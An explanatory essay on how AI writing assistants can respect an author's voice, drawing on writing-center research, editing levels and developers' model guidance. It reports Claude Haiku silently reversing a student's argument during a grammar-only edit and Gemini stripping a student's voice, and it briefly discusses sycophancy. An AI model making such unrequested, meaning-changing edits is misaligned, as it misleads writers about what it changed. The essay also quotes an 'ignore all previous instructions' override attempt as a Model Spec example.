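# How AI Assistants Should Give Writing Feedback Without Overriding the Author's Voice

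## Voice, ownership and where the problem comes from

An AI assistant is a system built on a large language model that comments on, edits or drafts text for a user. Help with writing is among the most common things people ask of assistants, and the text they get back is often more polished than their draft but less recognisably their own. Composition teachers and tutors in university writing centers have argued since the early 1980s about how to help someone with a draft without taking it over, and much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from them.

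In 2021 a university student began an opinion piece on self-driving cars with a chatty paragraph. We are always looking for the "next thing", the student wrote, and although a car that drives itself may sound like something out of *Back to the Future*, the technology was already in testing "even as this piece is being written". Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave the paragraph to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and asked it to expand on the ideas. The model's version dropped the film reference, the "we" and the acknowledgement of the reader. Its first sentence was about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement", and its last referred to "a complex dual potential". The new version is competent prose, but it is hard to believe that this student would have written it.

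Researchers made the request in place of the student, but it was an ordinary request and did not call for removing the film. An unrequested change is one that the writer did not ask for and that was not needed for correctness.

### Two senses of voice

Most people would say that the paragraph lost its voice, which could mean either of two things. On the older view, a voice is something distinctive that a person has and puts into everything they write. In *Voice in Writing Again*, Elbow (2007) traces enthusiasm for this idea to the 1960s, when a number of writing teachers, including Elbow, promoted voice, some of them as the expression of a true self. Sceptics replied that the self in a text is a product of culture and circumstance. By 2007 the sceptics had more or less won in the academic journals, but students had taken no notice. Elbow quotes one who rejected a teacher's revision because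 "it took away some of my personal voice in some places".

The other view puts voice partly in the reader. Matsuda (2011), in *Voice in Digital Discourse*, defines voice as the combined effect of all the features of language and presentation that a writer chooses, deliberately or not, from a stock shared with other people. A shorter version is "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible". A comedian impersonating a politician needs only a few characteristic features, used consistently, for the audience to fill in the rest. According to Matsuda, written voice works the same way. The text conveys a version of the writer's self-image, and readers interpret it in their own way.

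Readers imagine an author even when they have very little to go on. Matsuda (2015), in *Identity in Written Discourse*, summarises an earlier study, written with Christine Tardy, of the blind review of a manuscript for an academic journal. The reviewers didn't have the author's name, but they still formed a picture of the author from whatever features stood out as they read, rather than from a fixed set of markers. Matsuda also describes Jeffery's 2011 interviews with nine secondary-school teachers as they read student texts. The features the teachers associated with voice varied by teacher and genre.

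An editor trying to preserve a voice would work differently under each view. If voice is a signature, the editor should learn the writer's habits, perhaps from their other writing, and leave them in place. If voice is an effect on readers, a list of habits isn't quite enough, because a single detail may produce the effect. The film reference takes up a few words of the student's paragraph, yet it probably accounts for much of what a reader would guess about the student. An editor who kept the student's average sentence length and favourite conjunctions but cut the film reference would preserve the signature by some measures and lose the effect.

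On the second view, keeping every habit can also harm the writer. Matsuda's example is the heavy use of nouns made from verbs in academic prose ("the implementation of" for "implementing"). Some people despise it, but a newcomer who avoids it may strike academic readers as an outsider and lose credibility. A student who asks for help in sounding like an insider is asking for a change of voice, and it is not obvious that a helper has good reason to refuse. Elbow, who thinks each view catches something the other misses, compares a writer to a singer who begins with one note that resonates and, by singing it for long enough, gradually learns to sing others. A helper who treats the voice in the current draft as the writer's true voice could get in the way of that growth.

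Both camps could probably accept a definition of voice as the pattern of word choice, rhythm, stance and tone by which readers take a text to come from a particular person. This definition leaves open whether the pattern expresses a real self. It also implies that every text has a voice, which agrees with Matsuda's claim that voice is inevitable. Readers of the Gemini paragraph will also picture somebody, but that person won't be the student.

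### Ownership and appropriation

An edit can preserve a writer's voice and still change the argument. Another student in the same collection of essays concluded that, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to correct the grammar. In the version it returned, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, yet America is not ready. The model removed the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, which no longer supports the conclusion. A request to correct grammar sets a low level of edit, which is how far an editor may go on a scale from proofreading to restructuring. At that level, a careful editor makes minimal edits, each one the smallest change that corrects an error. The student's sentence contained no grammatical error, so the model should have left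 it alone.

The writer's ownership of the text suffered here. Ownership includes both the right to decide what the text says and how it says it, and the feeling that the text is one's own. A writer can have one without the other. They may approve every change and still feel that the result belongs to someone else, or feel entirely at home in a text whose argument a helper has reversed without pointing it out.

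Writing teachers call it appropriation when a helper replaces the writer's purposes or wording with the helper's own. The classic account is Sommers (1982), *Responding to Student Writing*. Sommers and two colleagues spent a year studying how thirty-five teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma commented on first and second drafts. They interviewed some of the teachers and their students, and had all thirty-five teachers comment on the same three essays. Their first finding was that comments can shift students' attention from what they set out to say to what the teacher wanted when commenting.

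Sommers says this is worst when a teacher marks errors of usage and style on a first draft, because the marks make those errors look far more important than they are at that stage. On one essay about the Super Bowl, the teacher wrote edits between the lines to tighten a paragraph's sentences and told the student in the margin to expand the same paragraph, which meant both polishing the sentences and replacing them. Writing teachers distinguish higher-order concerns (argument, purpose, structure) from lower-order ones (grammar, spelling, wording), but the comments Sommers collected gave students no way to tell which was which. The students' uptake, meaning whether they adopted, adapted, rejected or ignored feedback, was dutiful and timid. They made the requested changes and avoided the risk of any others, even where they sensed that the draft needed them. Some revised drafts were worse than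 the originals.

Sommers still wanted teachers to make substantial comments. One student had argued both that nuclear power was the least bad option and that it was quite safe, and Sommers thought the teacher should have pointed out that each argument undermines the other. Such a comment could make the student start over, but it isn't appropriation, because it serves the case the student was trying to make. On this account, the amount of help matters less than whose purpose it serves.

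Sommers later judged that "real" students are absent from her 1982 essay, and Rutz agrees in *Recovering the Conversation*. Although it draws on interviews, the essay relies mostly on close reading of drafts and comments, without the classroom talk that gave those comments their context. It makes a good case that appropriation happens and explains how, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

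The two colleagues, Brannon and Knoblauch, published an essay the same year that helps explain why teachers do this. Readers normally trust that an author meant something and chose the words to convey it, and they accept the author's right to say it that way. A reader who enjoyed one Dylan Thomas poem and is baffled by the next assumes the difficulty is a matter of interpretation, not a slip by Thomas. Teachers tend to withdraw this trust from students, and then they correct heavily or rewrite. They treat an odd phrase in a student's essay as a mistake when they would take the same phrase in a published essay as a choice. Any editor has to decide whether such a phrase is a choice or a mistake, and the student's film reference seems to have been wrongly treated as a mistake.

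### What happens in a writing center

Writing centers, the university services where tutors discuss drafts with writers one to one, have long had a way to handle this problem. A session usually begins with a question, and Harris (1995), in *Talking in the Middle*, gives "What would you like to work on today?" as a typical one. The tutor and student then agree on an agenda that fits the time, commonly half an hour or an hour, and move between reading, writing and talking. Stanford's *How to Talk to Your Students about Writing Tutoring* adds that the best sessions are often those where the student talks more than the tutor, and that the tutor may finish by asking the student to name the next steps.

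Stanford's tutors will not line-edit. A tutor who notices a clumsy list might explain parallelism (giving the items of a list the same grammatical form), rework one sentence with the student, and then ask the student to do the others. Writing centers differ in how much they limit a tutor's help. In minimalist or nondirective tutoring, the tutor mostly asks questions and leaves every change to the writer. In directive tutoring, the tutor explains, demonstrates or says what to change.

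The reasoning behind the restraint owes a great deal to North's *The Idea of a Writing Center* (1984), which contains the field's best-known sentence: "Our job is to produce better writers, not better writing." North was annoyed when he wrote it. A colleague had said he would not send a student to the center "unless there were something like twenty-five errors per page", and a survey at another university found that faculty referred students chiefly for grammar and punctuation, while the tutors there thought organization was by far the best reason to come. North rejected the idea of the center as a "fix-it shop" and held that a draft is an occasion to work on how the person writes. If the aim is to change the writer, appropriation hardly arises, because the tutor has no stake in the particular text.

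North admits that his aim can conflict with what the writer came for, since the text in hand is often the writer's only concern. Harris, who directed the writing lab at Purdue University, reports that students do become sullen, even hostile, when they learn that the tutor is not a free editor. Harris says most of them come round, and could recall only one complaint, among hundreds of evaluation forms each semester, that the tutor only asked questions. But forms that a center collects from its own visitors are likely to favor the center, and they measure satisfaction rather than improvement in writing. Later writers have been less sure of North. Sloan (2013), in *Are We Really Student-Centered?*, asks whether centers loyal to North's idea have understood what students need. The University of Wyoming has its trainees read the 1984 essay alongside a 2016 blog post by Mike Mattison, who had dropped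 North's essay from the syllabus.

### From tutor to assistant

An assistant faces the tutor's problem without most of the conditions that kept it manageable. The most obvious difference is speed. In half an hour, a tutor can work through a few passages, and the student makes the changes, judging each one first. An assistant can rewrite the whole essay in seconds, leaving the writer to find and undo the unwelcome changes. Sommers's study includes an early comparison between software and human feedback. The researchers ran one student essay through Writer's Workbench, a package of programs from Bell Laboratories that flagged misspellings and wordy phrases, suggested alternatives and scored the essay at an eighth-grade reading level. Sommers found its comments calm and reasonable compared with the teachers', many of which were hostile. Assistants' comments today are just as calm, but assistants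 can also do the revising, which the 1982 software left to the student.

Scale is another difference. A tutor who overuses semicolons affects a few dozen students a year, whereas a widely used model applies one set of habits to millions of drafts, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from three companies pushed essays in much the same direction. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports more than a billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the three leading uses, alongside practical guidance and information-seeking. An earlier study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers covered about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Writing fell over the year from 36% of use to 24%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, notes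 that people used ChatGPT more as an editor, translator and critic than as a sole author. Requests to edit or critique a text the user had supplied made up 10.6% of all messages. Users were sending some 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, so that would be roughly a quarter of a billion such requests daily, although one draft can easily account for several.

Many of these people don't want to become better writers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, shows that writing comes up more often in work conversations than in others, and that people are more than twice as likely to want a finished task or product from ChatGPT at work as outside it. Someone complaining to a landlord wants a good letter. A university can justify refusing to line-edit because it exists to teach, but an assistant that withheld the letter to help its user develop would be paternalistic,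 meaning that it would interfere with the user's choices without their consent for what it took to be their own good. Praising the draft and leaving it alone is no safer. Assistants are prone to sycophancy, which is telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy, and a writer whose argument contradicts itself may badly need unsolicited advice.

An assistant also often knows little about the person it is helping. Babcock, in *Writing Center Theory and Research*, describes a theory of the tutoring session, drawn from nearly sixty studies, in which the outcome depends on the background, expectations and temperament of both people. Harris's tutors learn these things by watching, listening and asking about writing habits that no draft would reveal. An assistant may have only the draft and a line such as "make this better". A student with a grade at stake, a manager in a hurry or someone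 writing a eulogy for a parent could have typed that line, and each would want different changes.

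## Finding out what kind of help the writer wants

A freelance copyeditor who received a manuscript with only the note "make this better" would ask the client what that meant before starting, because the fee depends on the answer. Editors have names for the different amounts of editing a client might want. Publishers disagree about the names, but the underlying scale is useful for interpreting what people ask an assistant to do.

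### Levels of edit

The table lists five levels, from least to most intrusive. Its description of copyediting follows the Bay Area Editors' Forum's *Editorial Services Guide*. The description of proofreading comes from *Proofreading versus Copyediting* (2015), a post on CMOS Shop Talk, the blog of *The Chicago Manual of Style*. The description of developmental editing comes from Editors Canada's *Professional Editorial Standards*, which calls it structural editing.

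| Level | What the editor may do | What the editor leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Check finished pages, more or less mechanically, before publication | Wording and content |
| Light copyediting | Correct spelling, grammar, punctuation and usage; make hyphens, capitals and numerals consistent | Transitions, parallel structure, content |
| Medium copyediting | Do all of the above; make structures parallel and key terms consistent; flag unsuitable figures of speech and ambiguous or incorrect statements | The flagged problems, which go back to the author |
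| Heavy copyediting | Do all of the above; cut wordiness, triteness and jargon; smooth transitions; move sentences; suggest and sometimes make additions and deletions | The overall plan of the text |
| Developmental editing | Reshape organization and content to suit the audience, medium and purpose | Fine corrections, which come later |

At every level of copyediting, the editor also queries conflicting statements and asks for advice when unsure how to resolve a problem. Editors Canada's *Definitions of editorial skills* adds that editors should try never to alter the intended meaning or introduce errors. By that standard, reversing the student's argument, as Claude Haiku did, would have been a fault even in a heavy edit.

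A medium edit limits some changes that could affect the writer's voice. The editor flags a doubtful figure of speech without cutting it, and changes passive verbs to active ones only if the client asks. At this level, an editor who disliked the student's comparison with *Back to the Future* could have queried it, and the student could have kept it. The editor may remove whatever seems trite only in a heavy edit, and people often disagree about what is trite.

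Editors don't use these names consistently. The Bay Area Editors' Forum warns that one publisher's medium edit may be another's "editorial proofreading". "Substantive editing" means heavy copyediting to the Forum and developmental editing in BCcampus' *A Quick Guide to Editing*, an open textbook. Several of the more laborious tasks in a heavy edit leave no marks, yet many people assume that a lightly marked manuscript has had a light edit. What matters to the Forum is that client and editor understand the client's instructions in the same way.

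### What people type

"Fix the grammar" is the clearest of the common requests. It means a light copyedit, or arguably part of one, and an editor working at that level leaves even a clumsy list as it is. People often type "proofread this" and mean the same thing. In publishing, proofreading begins once the text is final, but hardly anyone who pastes a draft into a chat window has finished pages to check.

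An editor should arguably look beyond the request. *Novice editors, reach up the value ladder*, a post on the Canadian government's Our Languages blog, advises editors to start by assessing what kind of help a document needs. It warns that novices dive straight into spelling and grammar, which many clients consider trivial. Assessing first seems right, but the advice is partly aimed at winning the client's respect, and an editor who concludes that a text needs restructuring still needs the client's permission to do it.

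"Make this flow" is harder to interpret, because editors classify flow in three different ways. BCcampus lists it under structural editing, along with overall organization. UBC Wiki, summarising the skills that Editors Canada recognises, lists it under stylistic editing, which refines sentences for a particular audience. The Bay Area Editors' Forum includes improving flow in a heavy copyedit but not a medium one. So the request could mean anything from adding a few linking words to reordering paragraphs. The most natural reading is probably a limited form of heavy copyedit, in which the editor only smooths transitions and moves the occasional sentence, without adding or removing points.

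A writer who says "make it professional" is asking for a different tone, and therefore a different voice. An assistant that kept the writer's chatty manner to protect their voice would be refusing the request. But the word "professional" doesn't specify a profession, and a solicitor's letter and a graphic designer's note to a regular client can both be professional while sounding nothing alike. The request also doesn't cover substance, so a plumber who wants a quote to sound more professional doesn't want the assistant to change the terms of the offer.

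A writer who asks "What do you think?" is asking for a judgement and hasn't authorised any changes. Editors Canada assigns this work in a publishing house to the managing editor, who assesses the material and decides how much editing it should get. A rewritten draft is a poor answer to the question because the writer would have to guess from the changes what the assistant thought, and couldn't easily tell an important change from a trivial one.

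### Setting an agenda

Tutors can talk to the writer before they read anything. In the staff handbook of the University Writing Center at the University of Texas at Austin, the tutor assesses the situation, greets the writer, explains the process, asks questions and sets priorities, and only then chooses a way of reading the paper. Tutors commonly ask what the assignment is, when it is due, what the instructor has said about it, how far along the draft is and which part is bothering the writer. They use the answers to set the agenda, which might put the thesis first and the citations last.

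Some of these questions follow from the center's rules. Texas tutors don't take on work due within two hours, so they need to know the deadline. They will discuss a take-home exam unless the instructor has forbidden it, so they also need to know what the piece is and what rules apply to it. Whatever the answers, they won't edit, proofread or rewrite. An assistant can usually do all three, so its help should depend more on the deadline, the kind of piece and the rules.

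The right feedback depends first on whether the writer is learning to write or just needs a piece of writing, and then on the genre and the reader. A joke that suits a newsletter could get a grant application rejected. The film reference that Gemini removed was fine in an opinion piece but would have been odd in an engineering report.

In an early draft, structural work comes before corrections, because the writer may still cut the paragraph with the faulty commas. But a writer with an hour left can use a handful of corrections and probably can't use a new structure. High stakes call for more care over meaning. A slight change to a friendly message usually matters little, but a changed date or a dropped "usually" in a statement for a visa application might do real harm.

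Rules can determine what help an assistant may give, whatever the writer prefers. A school may restrict AI help with assessed work, and an assistant will seldom know this unless the writer mentions it. The developer of a product can also set limits. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a math tutor for a ninth-grade student. The developer has told the model to give hints and never the full solution. When the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the right response is another hint. A college could similarly forbid its writing tutor to rewrite essays. If a student asked for a rewrite, the assistant should say that this tool won't do it, so the student knows to look elsewhere.

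### What Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic also uses it in training. It lists five things Claude should attend to in a request: the person's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so offering only one could be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want radical changes, so making "substantive edits to content" would be too liberal.

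Unstated standards matter most for voice. Askell and colleagues call them background desiderata, preferences that a user might not mention even when spelling out their goals. For instance, a programmer probably expects Claude to stay in the programming language they are already using. A writer might similarly expect an assistant to keep their British spelling, first person, or short sentences. Few writers would think to mention these preferences, even if asked, so the assistant has to infer them from the draft.

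Under the guidance on autonomy, Claude may voice concerns about how someone wants a thing done, but should then do it their way. Askell and colleagues accept any reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By that test, Claude should simply write the letter for the person complaining to a landlord.

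OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The new Spec has five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warnings against following instructions only literally and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which risks paternalism. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise that possibility, but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's second thoughts "as a decision the user has already made". If someone asks for help in making an angry email sharper, then, the assistant should do so, perhaps with a remark about waiting until morning, rather than quietly making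 the email milder.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The same is true of Anthropic's essay. Few editors would think a request to improve flow let them change the content. They would more likely wonder whether they could swap two paragraphs or cut a sentence that repeats an earlier one.

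OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models are now meant to adapt their style to what people prefer. This is good for writers because it removes one reason for a model to impose a style. It may not change much in practice, since the habits that Abdulhai and colleagues found in three companies' models probably come more from training than from any one company's written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

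A model may draw on old conversations to learn what a writer prefers. OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on this, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals. The model should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says so. Someone who once wanted a formal cover letter may not want a formal wedding speech. The model should also keep what the user stated separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference never outranks an explicit instruction. The section also covers private facts that could slip into a draft. In OpenAI's example, a user has told the model in an earlier conversation that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues.

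### Asking or assuming

OpenAI's plainest instruction on unclear requests, in the 2025 Spec, is that the model should provide a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should avoid trivial questions by assuming users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would. The 2026 version seems to keep this approach. KIberblick reports that the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask in "cases of genuine ambiguity".

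An assistant can reasonably guess how much editing a writer wants from what most people mean by the same request. Most people who ask for grammar corrections, for example, want only grammar corrections. But the assistant should take the style from the writer's draft, because a text edited to suit average taste won't sound like anyone in particular.

A clarifying question is worth asking when the plausible readings of a request would lead to clearly different edits, the draft doesn't show which one the writer meant, and a wrong guess would waste a lot of time. Assistants should probably ask less often than tutors do. A tutor's question takes a few seconds of a conversation that is already going on, while a wrong turn can use up a half-hour session. An assistant can redo an edit almost at once, but its question stops the work until the writer comes back to answer. A wrong guess still takes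 up the writer's time, since they have to compare the result with the original to find out that it was wrong. This hardly matters for a two-line email, but for a forty-page report the assistant should ask first or edit one page as a sample.

Asking a writer too many questions can also make the answers less careful. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warned that if agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) ask users to confirm trivial steps, users may get used to approving everything automatically. A writer asked to approve every comma may likewise start accepting changes without reading them.

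When an assistant guesses how much editing a writer wants, a lighter edit is usually safer because asking for more takes one message, which is easier than finding and undoing unwanted changes. But the writer may take a light edit to mean that nothing else is wrong. The assistant can prevent this by saying how it interpreted the request and what it left alone.

Suppose an applicant to a nursing program pastes in a 600-word personal statement and types "can you make this flow? due tonight". The statement begins with a grandmother's stroke, jumps to a warehouse job, and ends on a hospital ward where the applicant volunteers. The sentences are short and plain. Near the end of the warehouse paragraph, the applicant writes that a box never minds how you lift it.

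The applicant could be asking for smoother transitions between sentences and paragraphs, or for a better order of episodes. The deadline favors working on transitions, because the applicant can check a few altered sentences by tonight more easily than a new structure. The genre does too, because admissions staff read these statements partly to find out what the applicant is like, and they would learn less from a heavily rewritten one. The draft also has an obvious bad transition, where the warehouse appears without warning. The short sentences should mostly stay. An editor might find them choppy, but the applicant uses them throughout, so they look like the applicant's style. The assistant doesn't know whether the program restricts AI help. It can mention this and still do the edit, since the applicant decides whether to use the result.

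There is enough here to proceed without a question. The assistant could return the statement with its changes marked, and add a note like this:

> I took "flow" to mean the transitions between sentences and paragraphs, so I worked on those and kept your three episodes in their original order. I made five changes. The biggest is in the third paragraph, where the warehouse came as a surprise. I moved your line about the box to the top of that paragraph because it connects the job to looking after your grandmother. I left your short sentences alone. If you wanted the whole statement reorganized, I can suggest an order before I change anything. Some programs limit the use of AI in personal statements, so you may want to check the rules before you submit.

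In a college's writing tool where the developer allowed only hints, the assistant would point out the jump and ask what the warehouse has to do with the grandmother.

Even without such a rule, asking a question could be the better reply to a different draft. Suppose the statement is due in two weeks, and the applicant traces the decision to become a nurse to the grandmother in the first paragraph but to the ward in the last. If the assistant smoothed the transitions, it would be polishing paragraphs that the applicant may have to replace, much as the teacher did with the Super Bowl essay. It should leave the text alone for now and ask which account is true, or whether both are.

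## Asking questions or giving instructions

When an assistant asks the nursing applicant which account of the decision is true, it needs the answer, and only the applicant can give it. Tutors also ask many questions they could answer themselves. A tutor who can see that a paragraph belongs on page two may ask the student where it should go, hoping the student will learn more by working it out. Writing-center researchers have argued for more than thirty years about whether tutors should do this. Both sides believe they are protecting the student's ownership of the paper.

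### Brooks's case for doing less

Jeff Brooks named minimalist tutoring in a short 1991 article subtitled "Making the Student Do All the Work". Brooks thought that students' most common difficulty was paying attention to their own writing, so their papers seldom showed what they could do. A tutor who repairs the paper doesn't help with that difficulty. Dixon (2017), in *Strategy-Centered or Student-Centered*, quotes Brooks's conclusion that "the less we do to a paper, the better".

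Many of Brooks's techniques are physical. Sexton, in *Minimalist Tutoring…Online?*, lists the basic ones: the tutor sits beside the student, keeps the paper nearer to the student, asks the student to read it aloud, and doesn't write on it. These habits make it slightly awkward for the tutor to take over. Reading aloud probably slows students down enough to notice a missing word. Brooks's more advanced techniques are to point out strengths, to ask questions that lead the student to see a problem, and to set a small writing task and walk away while the student does it. Corbett (2015), in *Tutoring Style, Tutoring Strategy*, adds that Brooks advised tutors to copy the unengaged manner of a student who wouldn't take part.

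Asking questions appeals to anyone worried about voice because if the tutor never supplies a word, none of the tutor's words can end up in the paper. Carino (2003), in *Power and Authority in Peer Tutoring*, invents a session in which this works well, between a third-year chemistry student with a lab report and a tutor who studies literature. The tutor asks whether the student meant to put the thesis at the end, and the student explains that lab reports reason from the results to a conclusion. The tutor then points out that the report jumps from mixing the chemicals to heating them, and asks for a transition. The student offers one that begins "Once the chemicals thickened to a reddish syrupy consistency". The tutor could not have written that transition, and has also learned something about lab reports.

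Carino warns that such sessions are rare, and that directors like to use them to represent what centers do. Timothy Conklin described one he watched while training as a tutor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The student kept asking the tutor to choose an argument for her, and the tutor said that she didn't know which one to choose, because it wasn't her paper. Conklin thought that the student left with better writing and more confidence. However, this is one session, and Conklin had just read Brooks and was watching for Brooks's techniques.

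In a 2015 issue of the *Writing Lab Newsletter*, Brooks looked back on the article, written with less than three years of experience, and called it "no research—just experiential advice". Brooks still believed that students who want someone to fix their commas need something else, but also suggested opening a Proofreading Center next door, with the same staff, and charging the standard rate. Brooks thus conceded that wanting a clean page is reasonable, as long as nobody confuses it with wanting to learn. A university could offer the two services separately, but an AI assistant provides both in the same chat window.

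### Where the hands-off rule came from

Many centers turned this advice into rules. Carino lists the usual ones: never hold the pen, write on the student's paper, edit a sentence, or supply a phrase. In their 1996 essay "Are Writing Centers Ethical?", Irene Clark and Dave Healy asked why centers held to these rules so firmly.

Corbett and Carino report a largely historical explanation for why writing tutors avoid changing students' papers themselves. In the 1970s many American universities adopted open admissions and took in students they considered underprepared, and writing centers drilled those students in grammar. The drills gave people little reason to question who had written a paper. When centers began to work on argument and organization, faculty could more easily suspect tutors of doing students' work for them. The centers had little status and insecure budgets, so they were vulnerable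 to this accusation, and a director could answer it simply by saying that tutors never touched the paper. Clark and Healy called this a "pedagogy of self-defense", and thought that a precaution had gradually become a moral principle.

Carino accepts much of this but adds that tutors worried about plagiarism too, and that they used questions because they believed questions worked. That account seems fairer. A practice can begin in self-protection and still be good for students, so the history doesn't show that Brooks was wrong, though it does help show where the rule applies. Clark and Healy argued that no single author is fully responsible for any text, and that tutoring differs little from the help most professional writing gets before publication. For example, a chief executive isn't accused of cheating when colleagues rewrite half the annual report.

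A college that grades an essay needs to know whose work it is grading. This worry is older than AI assistants, but they make it more serious because they can write the entire essay. The college therefore has a reason to limit an assistant's help, even if direct instruction turned out to be the better way to learn. That reason doesn't apply to someone writing a complaint to a landlord, because nobody is grading the letter.

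### The case for telling people

The best-known attack on the hands-off rule is *A Critique of Pure Tutoring* (Shamoon and Burns, 1995), which looked at how people learn music and art. In a master class, a student plays and an expert says what to change. The student learns partly by imitation, and everyone admits that the expert knows more. Shamoon and Burns thought writing tutors could teach the same way, by showing how an experienced writer would handle a passage. Harris, whose tutors tried hard not to act as free editors, had made a similar case in 1983, arguing that teachers who want students to believe writing takes effort should do some of the scratching out and rewriting with them.

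The comparison with music is good but imperfect, because a cellist who copies a teacher's phrasing must still play the piece, whereas a writer who likes a tutor's model sentence can simply keep it. The Stanford practice of reworking one sentence with the student and leaving the rest addresses this fairly well, because the student has to apply the lesson to the remaining sentences. An assistant can do the same with one paragraph of a long draft, or demonstrate on an invented sentence.

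Carino bases his argument for telling on authority, by which he means knowledge of the kind of writing the student is doing. He invents a freshman who has to review a campus production of *Oleanna*. The student spends the first page on driving to the theater with friends and finding a parking space at the last minute. One tutor asks why that page is there, whether readers need it, and how it relates to the play. When the student, getting nowhere, asks whether to take it out, the tutor replies, "That's up to you."

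In a second version, the tutor asks whether the student has ever written a play review. The student hasn't, and the assignment sheet gives only a length and the date of the play. So the tutor explains that a review helps readers decide whether to see a play and should get to the play quickly. The tutor tells the student to cut the journey and begin with a line from later in the draft: "Oleanna is a play that will make people think."

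Carino thinks a tutor who only asks questions abuses power by withholding something the student needs. When the tutor asks about the opening of a student's review, the student can tell that the tutor dislikes it. The student will probably cut the opening for that reason, without learning what a review is for. This harms the student's ownership of the review at least as much as a plain instruction with a reason would.

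The student had explained that the play was "really serious, heavy" and that the parking story was meant to make the start interesting. The directive tutor agrees that an interesting start is good, but then recommends a rather flat one. A tutor who cared about the student's voice could have explained the convention and then helped the student write a livelier opening about the play itself.

In a 1999 book, Nancy Grimm objected to nondirective methods on political grounds, writing that they "protect the status quo and withhold insider knowledge". Questions work well for students who learned academic conventions at home or in a good school, because they have something to recall, but students from outside that culture have to guess what the university expects. Corbett notes that Grimm drew on the education scholar Lisa Delpit, another advocate of direct teaching. If Grimm and Delpit are right,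 a writing center that asks every student the same questions gives the most help to students who already know the conventions and need it least.

Owain Heyden, an undergraduate tutor at Oberlin College, describes a student asking where a sentence should go. Heyden replies, "What do you think?" The student gets angry and says that Heyden is the expert. Heyden points out that many students, including native speakers of English, don't know academic prose well enough to work out the answer, even with careful prodding.

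Grimm also calls academic conventions a "culturally specific performance", though they feel natural to those who grew up with them. So a tutor should present a convention as what certain readers expect, and preferably say why they expect it. For example, instead of telling a student that reviews "should" start with the play, the tutor can explain that readers want to know quickly whether to buy a ticket. The student can then decide whether opening with a two-line story would really put those readers off.

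Holding back may also leave people unaware of what they could ask for. White and Miller (2015), in *Senior-Thesis Writing Groups*, describe setting up groups for sixteen students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and then mostly staying away, to protect the groups' independence. The students replied warmly to a survey but treated every problem as their own to solve. One was "not really sure what kind of role the Writing Center could play". In the second semester, White and Miller came to more of the meetings. One of them heard a student talk about struggling to draft and, without being asked, passed on a chapter of a book that had helped her.

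### When telling goes wrong

Corbett, who has sympathy for both sides, retells a case that Anne DiPardo published in 1992. Fannie, a Navajo student, was taking a required composition course. Her tutor Morgan, who was African American, pushed her towards what Morgan thought of as a normal academic essay, doing most of the talking and often interrupting. This seems only to have driven Fannie further from any insight of her own. Fannie fits the description of the students Grimm wanted tutors to teach more directly. Yet Grimm, discussing the case, agreed with DiPardo that tutors need to practise "authentic listening". Corbett points out the irony that letting the student talk is about the most basic nondirective technique.

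The case shows how easily someone who sets out to share the rules can end up deciding what the essay is about. It doesn't refute Grimm, because Morgan could have explained the conventions of an academic essay and still let Fannie finish her sentences.

A tutor can also be wrong. In another of Carino's invented sessions, a literature student tutors a weaker chemistry student and again sees a thesis at the end of a lab report. This tutor says that a thesis usually comes at the beginning. The chemistry student thinks thesis sentences are for English papers but moves it anyway. The tutor was polite and even began with a question, but the advice was bad, and the student followed it because it came from a tutor. Carino thinks the tutor should have sent the student to the instructor with the question about the thesis and worked on wordy sentences instead.

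An assistant usually knows the conventions of a lab report, but it is less likely to know that a particular instructor wants the main finding in the first paragraph or that a department bans the first person. It writes just as fluently when it doesn't know these things, which may discourage a hesitant student from objecting.

Carino ends with a sliding scale. The tutor should ask more questions when the student knows more and the tutor knows less, and give more direction when the reverse is true. Carino admits that this is too simple and adjusts it for temperament. A timid student who knows the material may need a push to take charge of it, while an overconfident student who doesn't know it may need a warning or a question that slows them down.

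The scale usefully separates honest questions from tactical ones. A tutor who doesn't know how lab reports work might ask "Do you want your thesis last?" to find out. Carino calls the same question a "ploy" when the tutor has already decided that the thesis should move.

### Questions that work as instructions

*Directiveness in Tutor Talk* (Carstens and Rambiritch, 2021) applies speech act theory, which began with the philosophers John Austin and John Searle, to what tutors say. The theory treats speaking as a way of doing things, such as promising, advising or giving orders, and the grammar of a sentence doesn't settle which of these the speaker is doing. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is usually a request, though it is phrased as a question. Similarly, when the tutor in the play review asks whether the parking story is important for the reader to know, the question is closer to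 an instruction.

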